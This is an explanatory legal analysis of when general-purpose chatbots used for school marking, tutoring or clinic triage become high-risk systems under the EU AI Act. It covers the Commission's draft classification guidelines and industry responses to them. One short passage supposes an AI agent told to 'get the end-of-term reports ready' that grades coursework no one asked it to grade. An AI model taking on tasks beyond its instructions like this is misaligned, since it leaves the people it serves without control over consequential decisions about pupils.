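# When general-purpose chatbots used in schools and therapy are high-risk under the EU AI Act

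## What the AI Act regulates and who counts as provider or deployer

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Its heaviest duties for AI products fall on the makers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, control data quality, show that the system is accurate and provide for human oversight. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on the use its maker intends for it. This test works better for software that scores loan applications than for a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, which has no single use.

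A pupil, a teacher and a clinic might all use the same chatbot. The pupil practises algebra with it at home, the teacher uses it to mark the class's final essays, and the clinic uses it to sort overnight messages from people in distress so that the urgent ones come first. People disagree about whether the chatbot is high-risk in all, some or none of these cases, and the answer depends on a few definitions.

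### Models, systems and the high-risk label

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. Roughly, the model is the trained software and the system is the product a person uses. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do many distinct tasks and can go into a variety of other systems. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into something else. ChatGPT is a general-purpose system, and the GPT model behind it is a general-purpose model, as are Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the law regulates systems by the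 risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

"High-risk" is a legal status that applies only to AI systems, not models. A company that develops both a model and the chatbot built on it can therefore owe the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, and, if the chatbot is high-risk, the duties for high-risk systems as well. The Act's similarly named "systemic risk" category covers the most capable models and has a separate test.

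Legislators clearly expected this overlap. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. One of its annexes sorts high-risk systems by type for notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some of these systems before sale. One type is generative AI, "including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models". Under the regulation's rewritten rule on suppliers, anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider will get. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Being general-purpose therefore does not exempt a chatbot from the high-risk rules, although these provisions do not settle when a chatbot is high-risk.

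### Provider and deployer

The provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. This applies to free systems as well as paid ones. In the example, the provider is the company behind the chatbot. A school that commissions an AI maths tutor and runs it under the school's name also fits the definition, because the definition covers public bodies and "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

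App makers also count as providers. A start-up that licenses a model and sells a "wellbeing companion" built on it is the provider of the companion, while the model's developer remains the provider of the model. The Act's term for the start-up is "downstream provider", which also covers a company that builds on its own model.

A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. A clinic that uses a chatbot is a deployer, but a pupil who uses one at home or an adult who talks to one about a divorce is not. The position of a teacher who uses a chatbot for marking is less clear. Marking is professional work, so the exception for personal use cannot apply. If the school bought the licence and told its staff to use it, the school is the natural deployer. If the teacher used a private account without telling anyone,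 the teacher could be the deployer, since the definition covers individuals as well as organisations. One could also argue, however, that a teacher who marks for a school always acts under the school's authority.

The distinction between provider and deployer matters because the provider classifies the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this as a self-assessment supervised by market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. The provider must make the assessment before the system reaches the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Deployers mostly accept the provider's classification, but a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties.

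### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Intended purpose is the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for it is the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, including slogans, and technical documentation. A user's own purpose does not change the intended purpose, and a provider's private intention does not override sales materials that contradict it.

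Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from human behaviour one could expect, or from interaction with other systems. A receptionist who pastes patients' messages into an assistant meant for drafting emails is misusing it in this sense, even if their motive is good.

The European Commission points out in its draft that misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. The boundary is easy enough to draw for most software. But when a chatbot's maker advertises it as a help with anything, it is hard to name a use outside that purpose, and much of the disagreement starts with this difficulty.

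The European Commission calls a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls under the Act's list of high-risk uses. The purpose need only include a listed use. Human oversight does not take a system off the list, because the Act requires such oversight of high-risk systems. For example, a system that a provider sells for marking final essays stays on the list even if the teacher rereads every essay and corrects the marks. However, the human's role can help to show that the system only does preparatory or checking work.

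### The two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist on its help-desk site, starts with whether the product is an AI system. A chatbot is one because it infers from its input how to generate text. The checklist then covers the product's intended purpose, followed by the two routes to high-risk classification in Article 6.

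Under the first route, Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment under that law, meaning that an outside body checks whether it meets the requirements. Many regulated products fail the second condition and so are not high-risk under this route, as the European Commission stresses in its draft.

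A chatbot can fall under Article 6(1) even without hardware, because software can be a regulated product in its own right. The Commission's draft also expressly includes remote services. But Article 6(1) does not widen the product laws it refers to, so the first question for the clinic is whether medical-device law treats the chatbot as a medical device of a kind that an outside body must assess.

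The Digital Omnibus changed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. However, a component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. For example, the European Commission treats software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy as a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. The Commission also counts harm to mental health, such as psychological trauma that significantly impairs a person's ordinary activities, as harm to health. This could matter for emotional-support software, but only if the software is part of a regulated product.

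The second route, Article 6(2), does not depend on product law. It covers only the specific uses listed in Annex III, which fall under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and vocational training, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists four uses in education: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests.

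A chatbot does not become high-risk just because a school uses it. A head teacher can have it draft the newsletter, and a history class can interview it in the role of Napoleon, because neither use is on the high-risk list. Marking final essays, however, counts as evaluating learning outcomes, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring as its example of a high-risk use in education. The algebra practice is harder to place, because the same entry also covers outcomes used to "steer the learning process".

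Healthcare is not one of the eight areas in Annex III, but two healthcare uses are listed under essential services. These are decisions by or for public authorities on who is eligible for public healthcare, and the triage of emergency patients. A clinic that uses a chatbot to sort messages from people in distress may or may not be triaging emergency patients. If it is not, and the chatbot is not a medical device, the chatbot is not high-risk under either route.

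The list is exhaustive. The European Commission can add uses to it, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Adding a new area, such as companionship, would require new legislation. The Commission defends the narrow list as targeted and proportionate because it spares most AI systems in these areas from the high-risk rules.

A system that matches an entry in Annex III is not always high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider may exempt a system that poses no significant risk of harm and only does a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work for an assessment, improves work that a human has already finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system. A provider cannot exempt a system that performs profiling, which means automated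 processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. This rule could exclude a tutoring chatbot that keeps a record of each pupil's weaknesses from the exemption.

The AI Act allows high-risk systems if the maker and the user meet its requirements. On that condition, a school may use a high-risk marking system and a clinic may use a high-risk triage tool. Under the Digital Omnibus, the requirements for uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

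### The standing of the draft guidelines

Much of what we can say about borderline cases rests on the European Commission's draft guidelines, which are late. Article 6(5) set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines with a comprehensive list of practical examples (European Commission, *Article 6*). The Commission published a draft on 19 May. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed recent developments under the Act on 24 November and did not include adoption of the guidelines.

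The draft also predates the final text of the Digital Omnibus. Its chapter on regulated products still quotes the old definition of a safety component, so at least that passage will have to change. The passages on general-purpose systems may change too, so any argument that relies on their exact wording is provisional.

The European Commission says in the draft that even the final guidelines will not be binding, and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Still, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines, and Secure Privacy advises any company that departs from them to keep a file explaining why. Both firms have an interest in companies taking the guidelines seriously, but they are probably right that an authority handling a chatbot case will start from the Commission's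 interpretation. A provider that disagrees with that interpretation can still challenge it in court.

There are three views on how these provisions apply to general-purpose chatbots. The first is that the provider's declared purpose decides, so if a company clearly rules out marking and triage, its chatbot is not high-risk. The second, which has support in the Commission's draft, is that a chatbot sold for every purpose is also sold for the high-risk ones, and is therefore already high-risk. The third is that the debate about purpose misses some of the worst cases, because the list of high-risk uses leaves out harmful tutoring and companion chatbots.

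## The view that the provider's declared purpose decides

On this view, a general-purpose chatbot is high-risk only if its provider offers it for a listed use. A company has the duties for high-risk systems if it advertises its chatbot for marking final exams, but not merely because the chatbot can mark them. If a school uses a chatbot for marking when the provider hasn't offered it for that, the school is responsible for that choice. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, distinguishes designing a system specifically for a high-risk purpose from not preventing some uses.

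### The argument from the text

The argument starts with the wording of Annex III, whose entries on education and credit scoring cover systems "intended to be used" for tasks such as evaluating learning outcomes. The legislators could have written "capable of being used" instead. They used similar wording in the Act's article on supervising general-purpose systems, which refers to systems that can be used for at least one high-risk purpose. This shows that they knew how to write a test based on capability, yet they did not put one in Annex III. CEE Legal Matters notes that regulators might still cite that article against chatbot makers, since it shows that the legislators expected some general-purpose systems to break the rules.

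Under Article 3(12), the intention that counts is the provider's, as specified in the provider's own materials, including "the specific context and conditions of use". A company that calls its chatbot a helpful assistant has not specified a school, an exam or a grade. On this reading, a provider has not specified a use it never mentions, however easily a user could think of it.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, so a use can be entirely predictable and still not count towards that purpose. Providers must consider such misuse when they assess risks, but only if their system is already high-risk. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (2026) objects that the Commission's draft guidelines make intended purpose and foreseeable misuse hard to tell apart by counting foreseeable high-risk uses as part of a broadly marketed system's purpose.

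The last step comes from Article 25(1)(c), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*. Under this rule, a third party becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", that "has not been classified as high-risk", so that the system becomes high-risk. The rule therefore implies that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk. It also applies only if the third party changes the intended purpose, and a school that used a chatbot for marking would not be doing so if that purpose already included marking.

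Article 25(2) also suggests that a provider's silence does not by itself make a system high-risk. It requires the original provider to help the new one unless the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception implies that some providers have sold systems that were not high-risk without making such a statement. There would be far fewer of these providers if silence were enough to make a system high-risk.

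These steps are not equally strong. The first two show that capability alone does not make a chatbot high-risk, and I doubt anyone could read Annex III otherwise.

The argument from Article 25(1)(c) is weaker, because a general-purpose system that "has not been classified as high-risk" could be a chatbot whose maker consistently rules out high-risk uses. It does not follow that every general-purpose chatbot falls outside the high-risk class. The exception in Article 25(2) is inconclusive for a similar reason, since the providers who do not rule out a change to high-risk use could be makers of single-purpose products such as spellcheckers. Article 3(13) does not settle whether a chatbot sold as a help with any task is sold for marking students' work.

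### What the legislators changed between 2021 and 2024

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk and had no rules for general-purpose AI. According to the European Parliament, the Council and Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had first tried a different solution.

The Council agreed its text on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 4b of that text would have required general-purpose systems that could be used as high-risk systems, or as components of them, to meet high-risk requirements. In a statement to the German Bundestag, Muller quotes the clause that made this possible, under which any reference to the intended purpose was to be read, for general-purpose AI, as a reference to the possible use. Muller treats the clause as a modified version of a "foreseeable use"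 test. A provider could have avoided these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses, in good faith, in its instructions or accompanying information, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

Parliament's June 2023 text instead placed duties on the developers of "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models, however the models were used. It also made a third party the provider if that party substantially modified a general-purpose system that "has not been classified as high-risk" in a way that made the system high-risk. That phrase remains in Article 25(1)(c). The final Act of 2024 put the duties for general-purpose models in a separate chapter and kept the high-risk duties for systems. It contains neither the Council's "possible use" clause nor the exception to it.

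This history supports the declared-purpose view in one respect. The Council wrote a clause to replace intended purpose with possible use, which suggests that it did not think the ordinary definition already covered every possible use. The legislators then dropped the clause. The Commission's draft guidelines refer to "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" uses, which comes close to restoring the clause without legislation.

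However, the drafting history does not show why the clause disappeared. Some negotiators may have thought that duties on models made it unnecessary, and others may have given it up as part of a wider bargain. The history also does not show that a disclaimer is enough, because the Council's rule on disclaimers disappeared too. In any case, the Court of Justice would look first at the Act's wording, context and aims, and only then at its drafting history.

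### Who knows how people use the chatbot

The practical argument is that a chatbot's maker lacks the facts needed to meet the high-risk duties. Showing that a marking system is accurate requires knowing what it marks. A system that marks twelve-year-olds' essays needs different accuracy tests from one that marks nursing exams, and a wrong mark matters more if it decides whether a student qualifies. The school knows the pupils, the marking scheme and what depends on the grade. Similarly, a clinic knows whether its chatbot sorts appointment requests or messages from suicidal patients, and whether a nurse reads them within minutes or the next morning.

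The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for business software companies, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that providers of general-purpose systems may be unable to effectively control or see what customers do with them. It adds that a system is classified when it reaches the market, when the provider cannot yet know of a high-risk use that a customer will choose later. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, supports the point about visibility in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. He writes that monitoring every use may be "difficult, if not impossible" where a provider sells access to many customers through a programming interface.

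This argument is persuasive for a company that supplies thousands of app makers. It is less persuasive for a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers and sells a special edition to schools, because that company knows who its customers are and can ask them what they do with it. A provider's lack of knowledge is also a better reason to share the work of testing than to decide that the provider has no duties.

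BSA also makes an argument about proportion in a second paper, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems...* (2026). It says that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use of a system built for many purposes. A test that requires this, it argues, classifies systems by capability rather than intended purpose and erases the difference between general-purpose and high-risk systems. The head teacher who drafts a newsletter would then be using a high-risk system. BSA somewhat overstates what the Commission asks for, since the draft requires providers to set clear and consistent limits in their materials, not to block every such use technically. Its point about proportion still holds for a chatbot whose provider has not addressed high-risk uses.

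The practical argument also depends on someone choosing the high-risk use, which may not happen with AI agents. Schnurr describes a general-purpose system that can plan and use other software, and that starts contributing to a high-risk purpose nobody deployed it for. A school might ask such an agent to "get the end-of-term reports ready" and find that it has graded the coursework. The provider did not declare grading as a purpose, and the school did not clearly choose it. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to such cases.

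### Who holds the view, and where they differ

Most defenders of this view represent or advise companies that the high-risk duties would burden, which is a reason to check their reading against the text but not to reject it. The law firm DLA Piper goes furthest, saying in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, not the provider, defines the intended purpose. Taken literally, this contradicts Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. The claim makes more sense if it means that a user who gives the tool a high-risk purpose may become the provider of a high-risk system. DLA Piper also concedes that the Commission's draft guidelines complicate its position, because they effectively presume that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes.

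The BSA stays closer to the Act's wording. It wants the Commission to accept that a system is not high-risk if its provider presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. For regulated products, it likewise proposes that a statement in the contract or documentation could establish that a chatbot is not meant as a safety component.

In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), ACT, an association of small app developers, makes a narrower claim: the Commission should classify a product by its stated purpose, not by the "theoretical capabilities" of the model inside it. A start-up's journalling app built on a general-purpose model would then not be high-risk just because the model could also grade exams. This claim is easier to defend because the app has a definite purpose, and ACT cites the Commission's own draft in support.

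The two associations disagree about when a customer becomes responsible for a general-purpose system. The BSA says that any high-risk use by a customer changes the system's intended purpose and makes the customer responsible. ACT, whose members are often those customers, wants assurance that ordinary configuration, fine-tuning or use in a new context will not unexpectedly make someone a provider. Schnurr shares that worry. In his paper, part of a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, he assumes that a chatbot can reach the market without being high-risk and that a company which turns it into a recruitment filter becomes the provider. He is less sure about a university whose lecturers use a chatbot to write exam questions and model answers, and then grade by hand. He warns that if this counted as changing the purpose, many ordinary users could become providers of high-risk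 systems.

The digital-rights group CDT Europe also supports part of this view. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the group accepts that deployment can turn a general-purpose model into a high-risk one, whatever its first provider intended. The declared-purpose view also places the change at deployment. But CDT Europe wants the high-risk list to cover more uses in education, so its agreement with the software companies is limited.

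### The objection that a disclaimer shifts every duty

If the declared purpose decides whether a chatbot is high-risk, a company can avoid the high-risk duties by writing "not for grading or triage" in its terms. The duties then fall on whoever uses the chatbot for those purposes anyway, which may be a primary school with no engineers and no access to the model's training data. The school would have to document a system it did not build and show that the system is accurate, even though the company could do both.

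Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told CEE Legal Matters that the rules could be a "massive time bomb", because a business might become a provider without realising it. In the article's example, an employee screens job applications with Copilot although Microsoft forbids this use, which raises the question of whether the employee could make the company a high-risk provider. The same question would arise for a school if a teacher marked essays with a chatbot whose provider forbids that use. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

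One reply from defenders of this view is that an insincere disclaimer does not keep a system out of the high-risk category. Savova accepts that a provider cannot deny a high-risk purpose if its own documents refer to high-risk uses, and sales materials count as evidence of purpose under Article 3(12). A company that forbids grading in its terms could not rely on that ban if its advertisements showed a teacher using the chatbot to grade.

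Another argument is that the user has a choice. A school that reads the warning can keep the chatbot for lesson plans and buy a marking product whose provider accepts the duties. Victoria Hordern of the law firm Taylor Wessing expects that companies may start to advertise systems by their permitted uses as well as their performance, and Savova says that the most advanced buyers already look at those terms when they negotiate. Choosing products this way could work for a ministry or a hospital group that buys for hundreds of sites, but it does little for a small school that accepts standard terms or for pupils whose teacher never read them.

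The BSA replies that regulators and users are better served by one identifiable provider than by responsibility split between the company that changed the use and a supplier that had no part in it. This is a fair point about enforcement, but having one responsible party helps only if it can meet a provider's obligations. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These requirements do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk, so the disclaimer that keeps the chatbot out of the high-risk category can also deprive the school of the help it needs to comply.

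Schnurr identifies one possible remedy in Article 25(4), which requires suppliers to agree in writing on information and access and has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. He considers it unclear whether a supplier that has validly restricted such use must still cooperate under it. Even if it must, a school would have to get a written agreement from a supplier whose terms forbid what the school is doing.

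## The view that a chatbot sold for every purpose is already high-risk

On this view, a company that advertises its chatbot for any task has also offered it for marking exams, even if it never mentions them. The chatbot is therefore high-risk from the day it reaches the market, and the company must meet the provider's duties even if no school has yet used it for marking. The main support for this view is paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines. That paragraph also limits the effect of a disclaimer. On the declared-purpose view, a disclaimer can pass the provider's duties to the school.

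### What paragraph 12 says

The paragraph applies when a provider's materials present a system as suitable for all sorts of tasks and settings but fail to "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses". The European Commission will then treat the system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. A company can avoid this result by confining its chatbot to certain work, such as translation, or by leaving it broad and ruling out the high-risk uses.

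The draft adds contracts, terms of service and usage policies to the materials that count under the Act's definition of intended purpose. A provider can therefore point to a ban in its usage policy to support its case, but an authority can also rely on a contract that lets a customer use the chatbot for grading.

The next sentence applies the rule "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Read literally, this means a use might count even if it is neither. A text-only chatbot could then count as intended for recognising faces. The Commission is very unlikely to want that, so it makes more sense to read the sentence as covering only the high-risk uses that a system can perform and that people will predictably try. Marking essays easily meets both conditions. However, the draft does not say which uses the provider of a general-purpose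 chatbot must then prepare for, and testing how well it marks history essays reveals little about how well it ranks applicants to a nursing course.

According to the Commission, a clause in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses does not keep a chatbot out of the high-risk category if the company's presentation of the product, including its examples, "effectively provides for or promotes such uses". A chatbot is therefore high-risk if its terms forbid grading but its advertisement shows a teacher using it to grade coursework. The Commission also wants limits to be described "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials. A teacher would learn very little from a clause that forbids "high-risk uses under the AI Act", though a lawyer may find it clear. "Do not use this product to award marks that count towards a qualification" would be more concrete.

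These last two sentences set slightly different standards. If the overall presentation decides, one old blog post about grading should not undo a ban that appears everywhere else, but it might if the limits must be coherent across all materials. A large company has thousands of help pages, customer stories and recorded talks, so this difference could decide a case.

William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* concludes that if a system's broad purpose includes one high-risk function, the whole system is high-risk. Similarly, the draft's chapter on listed uses, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), states that where a listed entry concerns the evaluation of people, it makes no difference whether evaluation is the system's sole purpose or one of several.

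On this view, a school's chatbot could be high-risk because its maker advertises the same product to recruiters. The school would then be the deployer of a high-risk system. Uuk reports that from 2 December 2027, certain deployers of Annex III systems must assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. A school in that group might have to carry out the assessment for a chatbot it uses only to write newsletters.

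The Article 6(3) exemption would rarely help the company. It depends on the tasks the system is intended to perform, and the European Commission wants the conditions interpreted narrowly. A company that sells a chatbot for every purpose can't easily claim that the chatbot does only narrow procedural or preparatory work. The company also can't argue that the chatbot does little harm in practice, because the Commission says there is no separate assessment of risk beyond the listed conditions.

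### The case for a broad reading

The simplest argument for paragraph 12 is that it matches how people ordinarily talk about purpose. A firm that hires out vans "for any load" intends them to carry furniture, even if its website never mentions furniture. Chatbot companies likewise earn money by promising help with whatever comes up, which weakens any claim that they never had a particular task in mind.

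Another argument concerns fairness between companies. Suppose a small firm sells a program for marking final history essays and describes it honestly. The program is on the high-risk list, so the firm has to manage its risks, document it and show that it is accurate. A chatbot company whose product marks the same essays would have none of these duties if it could avoid them by saying on its website only that the product helps teachers with their work. Companies would then have a reason to describe their products as vaguely as possible. Under paragraph 11 of the draft, however, a provider that intends its system for several contexts should describe them, "leaving no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use".

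Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission also tries to stop companies from escaping the rules by dividing a product into harmless-looking parts. If several AI systems together influence a decision about a person, it assesses them as one system. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), gives the example of AI agents that supply data to a decision-making system.

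Combined with paragraph 12, this rule offers an answer to a case that the declared-purpose view handles badly, in which an agent grades coursework although nobody chose grading as a purpose. The European Commission treats an agent's linked actions as one high-risk system only if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. If the provider sold the agent for any administrative task in a school and excluded nothing, grading counts as an intended purpose under paragraph 12. The provider would then be responsible for a risk it could foresee, and the school would not become a provider by accident.

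Supporters can also cite Article 75(2), which covers the supervision of general-purpose systems that can be used for a high-risk purpose. It implies that some of these systems have high-risk duties. But this is modest support, because the article allocates supervision and does not classify systems. It would still apply to some chatbots under the declared-purpose view, since some companies openly offer a general-purpose chatbot for a listed use. The article shows that a general-purpose chatbot can be high-risk, which hardly anyone disputes, but leaves open whether one is high-risk when its provider says nothing about listed uses.

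### Foreseeable use and foreseeable misuse

The main difficulty with paragraph 12 is that it relies on foreseeability to decide what the intended purpose includes, while paragraph 10 excludes foreseeable misuse from that purpose. If a company can foresee that teachers will mark essays with its chatbot, marking could count either as part of the intended purpose or as foreseeable misuse. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry objects to this overlap.

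One can reconcile the paragraphs for some products. Take a chatbot that its provider sells only for legal research. A teacher who marks essays with it is misusing it, even if the provider could have predicted this, because marking falls outside the product's defined purpose. If the chatbot is instead sold for any task, marking is one of those tasks and so isn't misuse. On this reading, foreseeability doesn't add uses to a purpose that the provider has defined. For a chatbot sold for any task, it only identifies which tasks are realistic enough to matter.

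This works less well for a company that has tried to exclude marking but has done so badly. Suppose its terms forbid marking, its instructions don't mention it and its home page advertises help with any task. A teacher who marks essays with the chatbot is breaking the terms, which most people would call misuse. But the company has not limited the chatbot consistently, so under paragraph 12 the same act may fall within the intended purpose. The draft gives no way to decide whether the marking is misuse or part of the intended purpose.

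The Chamber also objects that nobody can define every use in advance, because uses evolve and AI systems may adapt after release. This is true, but under paragraph 12 a provider needs to exclude only high-risk uses, and those in Annex III are on a closed list that it can read before writing its terms.

Paragraph 77, in the chapter on listed uses, is formally consistent with paragraph 12, though it first appears to contradict it. It says that a system's intended use is identical to its intended purpose "as defined by the provider", and that a system whose purpose does not include a listed use cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2). But it refers the reader back to the section containing paragraph 12 for the meaning of intended purpose. Paragraph 77 therefore sets out what follows from a system's purpose once that purpose has been determined under paragraph 12.

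"Deemed" still conflicts with "defined by the provider". To deem something is to treat it as true for legal purposes whether or not it is. A company that has never considered exam marking has not defined its chatbot as a marking tool, but under paragraph 12 the Commission would treat it as if it had. The legislature can create such a legal fiction, but non-binding guidelines can only interpret the law. BSA objects in its September paper that the Commission should not make such fundamental changes "through secondary guidance".

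A court might more easily accept the paragraph as a presumption, which is how DLA Piper reads it. The court could treat selling a chatbot for every purpose as evidence that the provider also intends the obvious high-risk uses, then weigh that against other evidence, such as the price, the customers the company approaches and what it tells them. The draft does not provide for this weighing, since the only exception it mentions is for a consistent limit.

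The rule in paragraph 12 on contradicted disclaimers is the most likely to survive a challenge, because the Act itself counts sales materials as evidence of purpose and lawyers who favour the declared-purpose view accept this. The rule on silence is the most vulnerable, because the Act's definition requires a specification of "the specific context and conditions of use" and the rule has to treat a general promise of help as one.

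Paragraph 77 also notes that two entries in Annex III do not use the words "intended to be used" as a requirement. One of them, point 5(d), includes triage of emergency patients, so the argument from those words is a little weaker for a clinic's triage chatbot than for a school's marking chatbot. This difference is unlikely to matter much, because the Commission says elsewhere in the chapter that classification depends on intended purpose for the whole list.

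### How the test would apply to chatbots on sale

DLA Piper gives ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as examples of multi-purpose tools, and says that many providers of such tools explicitly advertise them for human resources, recruitment, legal research and decisions in the public sector. These uses all relate to areas listed in Annex III. In the firm's view, such providers may not be able to avoid high-risk status by adding an exclusion to their terms, and the test may set "a high bar". But the firm does not quote any company's policy or advertisement, and an advertisement can mention a listed area without promoting a listed use. For example, a chatbot that drafts job descriptions is used in recruitment, but it does not choose between candidates.

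Its remarks therefore do not establish that any particular chatbot is high-risk. Whether a chatbot from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral is high-risk depends on the company's current usage policy on grading, admissions, diagnosis and therapy, and on what the company currently promotes on its education and health pages. Companies revise both, so a chatbot could change category even if its software stays the same. The cases in the table are invented and do not describe any real company's terms.

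| What the policy says | What the sales pages show | Likely result under paragraph 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about grading, admissions or triage | "An assistant for any task" | High-risk |
| Forbids grading | A teacher grading final coursework | High-risk, because the presentation contradicts the ban |
| Forbids grading | "An assistant for any task", with no mention of schools | Unclear, because the ban appears in only one place |
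| Allows grading if a teacher reviews each mark | Lesson planning and help with marking | High-risk, unless an exemption applies |
| Forbids awarding marks that count, deciding admissions, triaging emergency patients and every other listed use, and all other documents repeat this | Lesson plans, newsletters and appointment letters | Not high-risk under Annex III |
| Forbids diagnosis | A clinic sorting patients' messages by urgency | Depends on whether the sorting is emergency triage |

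In the fourth case, the company allows grading only under human supervision. That is probably responsible towards the pupils, but it confirms that the company accepts grading as a use, and human review does not take a system off the list of high-risk uses. The company might still qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption if the chatbot only prepared the teacher's work or improved marks that the teacher had already given. Otherwise, the policy would count against the company more than a flat ban on grading would.

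The last case shows a limit of the approach for health. A ban has to match the use that the list names, so excluding diagnosis does not exclude triage. Paragraph 12 may also have less effect on therapy than on education. Most healthcare uses can become high-risk only through medical-device law, which has its own test of what a product is for. A broad advertisement might show that a chatbot is intended for emotional support without showing that it is a medical device.

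A company could also sell separate editions, such as a school edition that excludes grading and a business edition that includes recruitment, each with its own instructions and sales pages. The business edition should not make the school edition high-risk if the two are separate AI systems. But if they are the same chatbot under different branding, an authority could treat them as one product and read all the materials together. The draft's rule against splitting does not settle this, because it concerns parts that jointly influence a decision, and two editions sold to different customers do not jointly influence one.

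Paragraph 12 may change companies' documents more than it changes who does the testing. A provider can meet its standard by removing every reference to grading and consistently banning it in precise terms, even if the chatbot still grades essays for anyone who asks. The paragraph covers what the provider presents and promotes, and it does not require the software to refuse. A button labelled "Grade this essay" would surely count as presentation, but the chatbot's ability to answer such a request would not invalidate a clear and consistent ban. A company with such a ban would be in the same position as on the declared-purpose view, and a school that ignored the ban could become the provider.

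The two views reach the same result for companies that take this advice, but differ on companies that say nothing or contradict themselves. A rule that made those companies either accept responsibility for grading or ban it would still be useful to schools, because a head teacher could find out before buying which the maker had chosen. If every maker chose the ban, the rule would not produce a tested marking tool.

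### Responses to the consultation

The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. The next day, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, an article for the news service MLex, that business groups feared the draft guidelines would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI.

BSA made the objection most sharply in its response of 15 July, which said that paragraphs 11 and 12, together with paragraph 90, "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category". Paragraph 90 denies the Article 6(3) exemption to a system that forms part of a larger system that influences decisions about individuals. BSA's claim goes too far, because a general-purpose chatbot whose provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses stays in the category and outside the high-risk rules. Paragraph 12 would eliminate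 only general-purpose chatbots that have neither these exclusions nor high-risk duties. Such chatbots may make up a large share of the market, but the Commission has reason to worry about them.

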